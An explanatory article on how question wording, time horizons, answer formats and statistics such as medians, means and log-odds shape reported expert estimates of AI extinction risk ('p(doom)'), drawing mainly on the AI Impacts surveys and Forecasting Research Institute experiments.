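# Measuring p(doom): how question wording, time horizons and definitions affect apparent changes in AI risk estimates

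## What does a stated p(doom) measure?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the probability a person assigns to artificial intelligence causing human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. People differ in what they mean by doom. Some have in mind people using AI to build biological weapons, others AI systems escaping human control, and many include both. The probability is subjective. Someone who gives 20% is describing how strongly they expect the event, not how often it has happened before.

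Researchers have collected such estimates since 2016, and some have risen. It is harder to tell whether respondents have become more worried, because their answers also depend on how the question describes the catastrophe, what deadline it sets and what form the number must take.

The term "p(doom)" is older than the surveys. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, relying on a 2023 New York Times article, traces it to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with spreading it. The term reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, and a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger,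 who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%.

### Who collects the numbers

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) polled researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the 2023 results, based on 2,778 respondents.

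The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, practised forecasters and the public for specific forecasts and then tracks their accuracy, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. Its questions about catastrophe specify how many people die or survive. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), citing The Economist, reports that the median AI expert in a 2022 tournament gave a 3.9% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100.

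Safety researchers have also polled each other, usually in small, one-off surveys. One listed by AI Impacts went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied.

Journalists mostly gather figures that people have given elsewhere, though some run their own surveys. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk that AI causes extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050.

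### The view, the item and the number

A sentence such as "her p(doom) is 10%" involves three things. Her view is how likely she thinks the catastrophe is. The item is the one question she was asked, including its exact wording and answer format. The number is what she wrote or said in response.

A person can sincerely give more than one estimate of the risk. In June 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, told an audience at the research organisation METR that his own impression put the risk above 50%, but that he said 10% to 20% once he allowed for what other people thought. A survey that asks for a single number would record only one of these estimates.

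People who state a p(doom) in public choose which question they are answering, and often leave part of it unstated. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Hubinger's figure alongside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. These figures don't show which of the three is most worried, since Williams might give a much lower figure without his condition and Hubinger a higher one without his deadline. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) gives this kind of ambiguity as its first reason for dropping the term.

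People who repeat an estimate also tend to drop or change the wording that defined it. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade". The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* changed this to "this decade", which cuts several years off the deadline, although the article itself has the right phrase. L'Express gives a plain 10% within ten years and attributes it to Coxon. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct a similar error in its own report. It had asked experts what share of their fellow panellists would one day say that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and it reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of the scenario. A comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of that panel, records the correction.

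A simple model keeps the pieces apart:

answer = item effect + view + noise

The item effect is how much a particular question raises or lowers people's answers. Noise is variation from things like rounding, haste or misreading, which could change a person's answer to the same question next week even if their views stayed the same. The model is crude because it assumes that an item shifts everybody equally, whereas a 2050 deadline surely matters more to someone who expects powerful AI in 2060 than to someone who expects it in 2030. Still, it is good enough to show where a difference between two numbers can come from.

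### From 5% to 10%

Percentages are a poor scale for that sum. If a wording added five points to every answer, it would move one person from 1% to 6% and another from 98% to 103%. Statisticians therefore often convert a probability p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A 5% event has odds of 1 to 19 and log-odds of −2.94, a 10% event has odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of −2.20, and a 50% event has log-odds of 0. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so adding an item effect can't produce a probability above 100% or below 0%.

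A move from 5% to 10% is a rise of 5 percentage points, a doubling, or a rise of 0.75 in log-odds. All three descriptions are correct, but they can give different answers about which of two moves is larger.

| Move | Percentage points | Ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 5% to 10% | 5 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 1.1 | 0.20 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 1.06 | 0.75 |

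The change in the top row is close to zero in percentage points and would be invisible on a chart that runs from 0 to 100, but in log-odds it is nearly as large as the move from 5% to 10%. Log-odds can't represent answers of 0% or 100%, which some people do give, so an analyst has to drop those answers, shift them inward by an arbitrary amount, or work with medians.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was the 40% to 60% option. The organisers had adapted their question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where the median was 5%. Subtracting that from the midpoint of the 40% to 60% option gives a gap of 45 percentage points, or 2.94 in log-odds, but the two medians answer different questions.

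That gap reflects differences in both the respondents' views and the questions they answered. The paper lists several likely reasons for it. Most concern views, since the audience selected itself, its members were not AI researchers as a group, and the surveys were more than two years of AI progress apart. The others are that the Harvard question had an extra parenthetical containing the word "unimpeded", and that the audience ticked boxes while the researchers typed a figure. If these differences in the question account for 1.0 of the gap in log-odds, the views differ by about 1.9; if they account for none of it, the views differ by 2.9. The two medians alone can't show how much the question contributed. It is unlikely to explain all of so large a gap, but it could easily explain a gap between 5% and 10%.

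### Separating the item from the view

The cleanest way to measure an item effect is a split-ballot experiment, which randomly assigns each respondent a version of a question. The groups' views then differ on average only by chance, so any larger difference in their answers comes from the version. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned its survey respondents to one of three wordings of its extinction question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median answer was 5% for two of the wordings and 10% for the other.

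Researchers measure a change in views by asking the same question at different times. Each round of a repeated survey is called a wave, and what a comparison of waves can show depends on who answers. A panel surveys the same people in each wave, so researchers can see within-person change, such as a forecaster moving from 5% last year to 10% now. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is one example. Panels lose members over time, and those who stay may get better at the questions or simply repeat their earlier answers.

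The AI Impacts survey is a repeated cross-section, meaning that each wave asks a new sample. Its general extinction question was the same in 2023 and 2024, and the median answer rose from 5% to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The wording should therefore not explain the rise, provided that researchers read the question the same way both times (survey methodologists call this measurement invariance). For the 2024 wave, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and it analysed 1,580 responses. Some researchers may have changed their minds, but it is also possible that nobody did and that the new sample was somewhat more worried because of who published at those venues or who replied. Portfolio adds that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since their employers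 publish less than they used to.

### Median and mean

The same two waves look calmer by another measure. While the median doubled, the mean went from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The mean and the median differ so much because the answers are lopsided. If nine researchers say 5% and one says 95%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%, but the one high answer raises the mean to 14%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers to the general question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. For the December 2024 wave, Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives 1% and 25% as the lower and upper quartiles, the points that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of answers. Which tail looks longer depends on the scale. In percentage points, the upper quartile is further from the median of 10%, but in log-odds the lower quartile is more than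 twice as far from the median as the upper one.

A mean therefore reacts strongly to a few very high answers but barely changes if someone who said 1% now says 0.01%. A median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, but it can jump because people favor round numbers, with many answering 5% or 10% and few answering in between. If the midpoint of the sample falls near the edge of one of these clusters, a few different answers can move the median from one round number to the next. Something like this may explain the doubling. Over the three wordings together, 51% of respondents in 2024 put the chance at 10% or more, Portfolio reports; in 2023 the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, according to Grace and colleagues. If two or three in every hundred of the 2024 respondents had written 5% instead of 10%, the median for the three wordings together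 would have dropped below 10%. The change is still worth explaining, but the claim that researchers now think the risk is twice as high is stronger than these figures support.

### Are the numbers too ill-founded to mean anything?

Some critics think that care over medians and log-odds is wasted on such material. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reposted in autumn 2026, makes the fullest case. It argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is induction from past cases, as when an insurer predicts a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers. The essay finds no similar cases for AI extinction, because the proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents have no bearing on whether anyone will build superintelligent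 AI or lose control of it. The second is deduction from a trusted theory, which partly works for asteroid impacts because they are purely physical, but no such theory exists for AI extinction. The third is subjective judgement, and the essay argues that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better explanation than somebody's guess.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, adds that nobody can score these forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them name an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting to see whether they were right. This method is little use for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would survive to check them. Tetlock now takes part in a project that forecasts smaller AI disasters, which would leave survivors to score the forecasts.

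AI Impacts concedes much of this criticism and calls its results rough estimates. It replies that many people had assumed nobody working in AI was worried, and the answers show that this was false. Governments also act on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down. These are fair reasons to ask the question, but they give less support to the particular figure. The critics' argument still applies to a policy that would make sense at 10% but not at 1%.

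Even if the critics are right about nearly everything, p(doom) answers may still show whether people's views have changed. The essay objects to using the numbers in public policy, but it does not object to forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise, and one of its authors advises LEAP. A number with no sound basis as a forecast can still be a sound record of what somebody thinks, and that can be tested without knowing the true risk. One test is consistency. A person who puts 5% on catastrophe within a hundred years and 2% on catastrophe ever has contradicted themselves. The other test is stability, which can be measured by asking the same person the same question again after a fortnight without news and seeing how far the answer moves. If answers fail these tests badly, the problem is worse than the critics claimed, because respondents would have no settled view for the question to record.

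Some respondents may well be in that position. Omni reports that a group of those Svenska Dagbladet approached said too little is known to make an estimate. If the form had required a percentage, some of them would presumably have given one. Axios observes that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A researcher who writes 10% in that sense means roughly "I can't rule it out", and might have written 5%, or one in a thousand, if the question had suggested that figure.

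## How much did wording change the extinction answers in the AI Impacts surveys?

Since 2022, AI Impacts has asked randomly chosen groups of researchers differently worded versions of its extinction question, which partly tests how much wording affects the answers. Changing the wording shifted the average answer by up to five percentage points. This is small compared with the disagreement among researchers, but larger than any change in the average answer to a single version from one survey to the next.

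### Who answers, and which questions they get

AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, draws its sample from people who published at leading AI venues the year before. In 2016 and 2022 it used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and kept all six in 2024. It reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

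The invitation doesn't mention risk. In 2023 it described the topic as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts pays people to answer. In a 2023 pilot it offered $50 to one group and nothing to another, and extended the offer to everyone because far more of the paid group replied. About 17% of those invited took part in 2022 and 15% in 2023. In 2024 the rate fell to 10%, according to Portfolio, and AI Impacts then discarded nearly a quarter of the 2,052 replies because it had invited those respondents by mistake.

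Each respondent sees only a randomly selected part of the questionnaire. In 2023 nearly everyone got two questions that mentioned extinction. The first came early on and covered the overall effect of advanced AI. The second came at the end and was a split-ballot experiment, with three versions that went to about a half, a quarter and a quarter of the sample.

The five-outcome question has been in the survey since 2016. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point, and divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These range from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2016, the median probability for the worst outcome was 5% (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

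"Extremely bad" could cover a lot short of extinction. To find out whether respondents had such milder disasters in mind, AI Impacts added two direct questions in 2022, as explained by Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* It added another in 2023. All three ask for the probability that something causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and they differ as follows:

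- The general version names "future AI advances" as the cause.
- The control version names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year version repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years".

### The narrower event got the higher number

The table gives the results Grace and colleagues published for 2022 and 2023. The standard error, calculated here from their figures, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. It measures how far a sample's mean typically lies from the population mean.

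| Wave | Version | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | General | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 1.8 | 5% |
| 2022 | Control | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 2.1 | 10% |
| 2023 | General | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 | 0.6 | 5% |
| 2023 | Control | 661 | 19.4% | 26 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2023 | 100-year | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 0.9 | 5% |

In 2023 the mean for the control version was 3.2 points higher than the mean for the general version. The two groups were independent, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.01² + 0.63²), or about 1.2 points, which makes the gap about 2.7 standard errors. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 gap was larger, at 4.8 points, but there were so few answers that it was only 1.8 standard errors. The average of the two gaps, weighted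 by precision, is about 3.5 points, or a little over three standard errors.

The answers are incoherent as a group, because the control version's average was higher than the general version's in both waves. Any catastrophe that happens because humans can't control advanced AI is also one that AI advances cause, and the general version covers other cases too, such as people using AI to build a weapon. Someone with consistent beliefs would therefore never give the control version a higher probability than the general one. If every researcher were consistent, the control version's average would be no higher either, apart from sampling error.

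The survey answers don't show that any particular respondent was incoherent, because nobody answered both versions. A gap of 3.2 points would appear if every researcher gave the control version 3.2 points more, or if one in twenty gave it 64 points more and the rest gave both versions the same probability. Some researchers must be inclined to give the narrower event the higher number, but there is no way to tell which ones from the data. Most would probably correct themselves if they saw the two questions side by side.

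The anomaly has at least two plausible explanations. One is the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story about how a disaster happens can make it easier to imagine, and so seem likelier, than the same disaster with no story attached. The other is that the version about control is hard to parse. A hurried reader could take it to ask how likely humans are to lose control of AI, or how likely extinction is once they have lost it, and either reading would justify a higher number. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether respondents made an error of judgement or gave a sensible answer to a different question.

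Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the direct questions as "mostly consistent", which is fair on one measure, since the choice of version explains less than 1% of the variance in the 2023 answers. The rest is disagreement among people who read the same version. Framing had a much larger effect on the surveys' timeline questions. In 2023, the expected dates of two milestones that sound nearly the same were about 70 years apart.

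Wording differences matter more in comparisons over time, because the changes in the average are small. Between 2022 and 2023, the general version's mean rose by half a percentage point and the control version's fell by 1.1 points. Both changes are well under one standard error and smaller than the gap between the versions in either year. Comparing the control version's 2022 median with the general version's 2023 median would suggest that expert concern had halved, from 10% to 5%, even though neither version's median changed.

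### Two questions, two trends

On the five-outcome question, by contrast, the mean probability for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

These falls were more than sampling noise. There were 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. If they were as widely spread as the answers to the general version, the mean fell by nearly five standard errors. The share fell by more than four standard errors.

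The median stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, so the fall in the mean after 2022 came from the upper end of the answers. By Grace's count, 9% of respondents in 2022 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more, up from 3% in 2016. In 2023, only about one in ten put it at even 25% or more. The means and the upper tail show worry rising and then subsiding, a change that isn't visible in the medians.

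Some of the disagreement between the two kinds of question may still be due to chance. The direct questions drew only 311 answers in total in 2022, so they gave an imprecise measure of change. Averaging the changes in the general and control versions gives a fall of 0.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.5, which is compatible with anything from a fall of three points to a rise of nearly three. The five-outcome figures suggest a fall of between three and seven points. A real fall of about three points would fit both ranges, but only at the edge of each.

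The move from two venues to six changed who was answering, but it seems unlikely to explain the pattern in the data. Grace and colleagues checked some of the results and found that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had very similar opinions to the full sample. More importantly, respondents in 2023 answered two questions in the same sitting: one asked them to divide 100% among five outcomes, and the other asked directly for a single figure. Less worried newcomers should have lowered the answers to both, but only the five-outcome answers fell.

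The two kinds of question also differ in what they assume, but that doesn't explain why one answer fell while the others held steady. The five-outcome question takes HLMI for granted and the direct ones don't, so a researcher who came to see HLMI as less dangerous but more likely to arrive could coherently lower the first answer and leave the others alone. Timelines did shorten that year, with the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance moving from 2060 to 2047. But if catastrophe could come only through HLMI, then for the direct answers to hold steady while the conditional risk fell from 14% to 9%, the average belief that HLMI will ever arrive would have had to rise by more than half, for example from 60% to 93%.

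The 2023 means were also hard to reconcile. "Extremely bad" is the broader description, so it should get at least as much probability as extinction or permanent disempowerment, but it got 9%, against 16.2% for the general version of the direct question. The "extremely bad" question assumed that HLMI would exist, but this explains little of the gap, since most people would expect HLMI to raise the risk. It explains the gap only to the extent that respondents had in mind catastrophes caused by weaker AI before HLMI arrived. In 2022 the means were closer, at 14% and 15.7%. Grace had guessed from that year's medians (5% for the five-outcome question, 5% and 10% for the direct ones) that much of the "extremely bad" answer referred to disasters on the scale of extinction. The medians were the same in 2023, but the wider gap between the means gives her guess less support.

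The most likely explanation is the format of the five-outcome question. Its answers must add up to 100%, so raising the probability of one outcome means lowering that of another, and respondents have to consider the good outcomes while estimating the chance of the bad ones. Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability fell for both the best and worst outcomes, which looks more like a shift towards the middle outcomes than an increase in optimism.

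The surrounding questions may have contributed to the drift. In 2023, about half of the respondents rated their concern about eleven scenarios, including misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control, before they reached the five-outcome question. AI Impacts appears to have added the list of scenarios that year. People who have just thought about deepfakes may put more probability on "on balance bad" and less on "extremely bad". Software chose at random who saw the list, so AI Impacts could check this by comparing the two halves of the sample. If the half that saw the list gave lower answers for "extremely bad", some of the apparent fall in concern came from the order of the questions.

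### The jump in 2024

AI Impacts ran its latest wave in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median answer to the general version had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only about two percentage points, to 18.3%.

Press accounts give separate 2024 figures only for the general version. For all three versions together, Portfolio reports a mean of 18.2% from 1,489 answers. The 2023 mean, calculated from the table above, is 16.6%, so the pooled mean rose by 1.6 points. If the answers were as widely spread in 2024 as in 2023, that rise is about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not strong evidence of a real change. If AI Impacts divided the sample as it had in 2023, the control and 100-year versions together averaged about 18.1%, up from 16.9%, so the rise was probably not confined to the general version.

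SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* also gives 18% and 10%, but reports them as figures for all 1,489 answers, which combine three versions of the question. Comparing that 18% with the 16.2% from 2023 is therefore a mistake, because the 2023 figure covers only the general version. The error is small here because the general and pooled means in 2024 were nearly identical.

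When people answer in round numbers, the median can double while the mean barely moves, as in this example of 100 imaginary researchers whose answers all fall on the six values below. The "before" column is invented, but its median and the distance between its quartiles match those of the general version in 2023, and its mean is within a tenth of a point of that version's.

| Answer | Researchers before | Researchers after |
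|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 28 |
| 5% | 26 | 21 |
| 10% | 14 | 19 |
| 20% | 14 | 11 |
| 50% | 13 | 13 |
| 80% | 5 | 8 |
| **Median** | **5%** | **10%** |
| **Mean** | **16.3%** | **18.3%** |

Between the columns, five people move from 5% to 10% and three move from 20% to 80%. The first change doubles the median, because the middle of the group moves from just inside the cluster at 5% to just inside the cluster at 10%, but it raises the mean by only a quarter of a percentage point. The second change accounts for nearly all of the rise in the mean and doesn't affect the median. Neither statistic describes the other 92 people well, since their answers didn't change.

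In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, depending on the version of the question. The 51.4% must come from the control version, because only that version had a median of 10%, which means the shares for the other two must have been below half. The pooled share for 2023 was therefore between 44% and 48%. In 2024 it was 51%. The doubling of the median thus seems to reflect a rise of about three to seven percentage points in the share of respondents who gave 10% or more.

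A change in who replied could also explain the increase, and the lower response rate in 2024 makes that harder to rule out. Other answers in the same survey are mixed. The share who would feel most optimistic if AI progress were much slower rose from 5% to 9%, which fits a growing worried minority, but the share who preferred any kind of slowdown was 34%, against 35% in 2023. Concern about more familiar harms fell slightly. The share who saw false information such as deepfakes as a substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% to 83%, and the share who said the same of large-scale manipulation of opinion fell from 79% to 77%. If the new sample had been more anxious about everything, those figures should have risen too. These answers fit a modest rise in concern about catastrophe, mostly among people already inclined to worry, better than a general doubling. The 2024 answers to the five-outcome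 question would be a useful check, because concern on that question had fallen in the previous wave.

### What "at least 5%" covers

AI Impacts has a good case for its main conclusion, which is about the level of the answers. Its FAQ says the median researcher puts at least a 5% chance on extinction or something similar, and that this finding is robust across versions of the question. Every median supports this. The median answer to the five-outcome question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The medians for the direct questions were 5% or 10% in 2022 and 2023, and the median for the general version was 10% in 2024.

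The argument for pooling the versions is that answers to the narrower ones set a minimum for the broader one. To be consistent, a researcher who gives 5% for the next 100 years must give at least 5% for all time, and one who gives 5% for catastrophe through loss of control must give at least 5% for all causes. The control anomaly shows that respondents don't reliably reason this way, which weakens the inference from one version to another. This has little effect on the conclusion, because the general version reaches 5% on its own.

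AI Impacts also considered whether worried researchers had been more likely to reply. It asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top option, which described the subject as a particular interest. Among those who chose "a little" or "very little", the median for the direct questions was still 5%. Few people quit when the subject came up, since 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the final page. AI Impacts calculates that the medians would still have been 5% even if everyone who quit had been among the least worried.

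The figure is so stable in large part because many answers cluster at 5%. In the invented "before" group, 22 people would have to drop from 5% to 1% before the median fell below 5%, but five people moving up were enough to double it. Unlike the 10% figure from 2024, the finding of at least 5% can therefore hold despite a lot of bias in who replies.

A lower bound such as "at least 5%" is also a poor way to detect change. It was true in 2016 and in 2024, and it stayed true while the upper tail of the five-outcome answers grew and then shrank. It would still be true if the median rose to 40%.

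The claim covers only the four questions AI Impacts tried, all of which ask for a percentage. Grace and colleagues cite a separate study in which college graduates' answers changed by nearly six orders of magnitude when the researchers changed how they asked. AI Impacts also acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction and how much to disempowerment.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that many of them take an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. AI Impacts can answer part of this objection, since about half of the 2023 sample rated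 everyday risks before any question mentioned extinction, and only one question in the main sequence mentions it before the end. But the split-ballot experiment can't settle the matter, because all four versions of the question mention extinction. If the word raises everyone's answers, comparing the versions won't reveal it.

Answers look very different when the question doesn't mention extinction. Portfolio describes another survey, in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could name their main concern about AI in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which they regard as certain. It suggests that most researchers will estimate the risk of extinction when asked but would seldom bring it up first.

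## How far can the answer format move a stated risk?

Every version of the AI Impacts question asks for a percentage, so comparing the versions can't show how asking for a percentage affects the answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the risk of AI-caused extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 2%. When it showed them examples of rare events and asked for odds instead, the median was 1 in 30 million.

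### Two per cent, or one in 30 million

The experiment was a side project of the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, and his colleagues published the results in 2023.

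For comparison, they put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates, most of them from the UK and the US, according to Williams, a co-author of one of the institute's summaries. The graduates' answers looked sensible, with medians between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Their median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%, compared with 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. For extinction caused by AI, it was 2%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts.

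The institute then surveyed the same pool of people again with another method. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in X to give a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe.

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after examples | Ratio |
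|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The answer about AI fell by 13.3 in log-odds. The medians for the AI Impacts wordings, 5% and 10%, differ by 0.75 on the same scale.

Because this was not a split-ballot experiment, the fall could come from the new answer format, the added examples, or respondents answering the question a second time. To separate these effects, researchers would need to randomly assign people to four groups: percentages or odds, each with or without examples.

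In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger described one variation his team tried. When they removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents simply chose the lowest probability that remained. So the examples probably strongly influence the answers. These respondents also seem to have picked a number from the list to mean "less likely than anything you've shown me", rather than estimating a probability.

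When people answer in percentages, the median for AI is 40% of the median for all causes, and when they answer in odds, it is 50%. Dividing one median by another is a crude comparison, but the ratio changed little even though the medians themselves fell by a factor of hundreds of thousands. A format can therefore be useless for measuring the level of a risk and still be usable for comparisons, as long as the format stays the same.

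### How a scale changes an answer

On a whole-number percentage scale, the only answer below 1% is 0%. Someone who estimates a risk at 1 in 10,000 must answer either 0% or 1%, which is 100 times their estimate.

The range of a scale also suggests to respondents which answers are normal. In *Response Scales* (1985), Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. One group's options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", while the other group's started at "up to two and a half hours". About 16% of the first group reported watching for more than two and a half hours, against about 38% of the second. Few people know their viewing time exactly, so respondents seem to have assumed the middle of the scale was average and placed themselves there or a little above.

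People with no settled estimate of AI risk may pick a number to express "unlikely", which on a scale from 0 to 100 is around 5 or 10. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Asked on a New York Times podcast for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said that she had to be an optimist. When asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%.

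Examples affect answers through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

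The risk of dying from lightning is more informative than a spin of a wheel, and knowing it might improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the US would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, and he said the right answer was around 1 in 50,000. This was one person answering one question, and Karger says he doesn't know whether examples help on average.

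### Does 5% mean 5%?

If AI researchers behaved like the graduates, a median of 5% in the AI Impacts surveys would be almost no evidence of how likely they think extinction is. Katja Grace replies to this worry in the AI Impacts FAQ.

She first argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. She is right about rounding, although going from 0.0001% to 1% multiplies the estimate by 10,000. But her argument assumes that respondents have a tiny number in mind before they see the scale. The graduates don't seem to have worked that way. Their median for extinction from any cause was 5% in the percentage format, and 1 in 15 million later. Some people evidently do get from "very unlikely" to 5%. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so fewer of them may do this, but nobody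 has measured how many.

Grace accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. She says this would not change the median and would barely change the mean. The calculation supports this. If a quarter of respondents wrote 1% and all of them meant zero, correcting their answers would lower the mean by a quarter of a percentage point.

She also asks what higher answers would mean if 5% stands for less than 1%. Would 10% stand for less than 2%, and what would 50% stand for? If the many researchers who gave such high answers meant them literally, the true distribution would have many people above 10% and hardly any around 5%, which she thinks would be strange.

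That argument holds much better for the mean than for the median. Suppose that everyone who answered 5% or less in the previous section's invented "before" group of 100 researchers really meant zero. The mean drops only from 16.3% to 14.7%, but the median drops from 5% to zero, because the middle respondents answered 5%.

A population may also plausibly be split between high and low estimates, with few in between. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, and they barely converged after 50 to 100 hours of work each. The institute picked these people because they disagreed, so the results don't show how common either view is among AI researchers, though they are evidence that thoughtful people can be far apart, on both sides of 5%.

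Grace also says that, to her knowledge, only one study has found the effect. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the examples on superforecasters or experts, and nobody appears to have published such a test by October 2026. The round with the shortened list partly confirms the effect, since those answers also followed the examples, but it came from the same team and used the same kind of respondent. One result is a weak reason to throw out the researchers' median, though researchers could still be susceptible to the effect.

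Her last argument is that respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than the rest. If a few examples of rare events were enough to lower people's estimates permanently, these respondents would have come across such examples and lowered theirs. Similarly, a separate survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned.

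Both findings compare different people, though, and worry may lead people to read about AI risk as well as the reverse. The tournament is a better test, because its participants argued about the question for months. The experts' median for AI extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger doesn't read much into these changes, because there was other news about AI at the time, and he calls the dropout rate a big problem. Still, neither median fell by more than half. The superforecasters could give fractions of a percent, and their final median was still more than 100,000 times the probability the graduates gave when answering in odds.

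Morris (2023) explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that in most situations people treat a very unlikely event as if its probability were zero, but give it too much weight once somebody asks them to think about it. This may be a problem for Grace. If it happens with AI, more thought would raise the estimates, and high numbers from the people who have thought most would not be reassuring.

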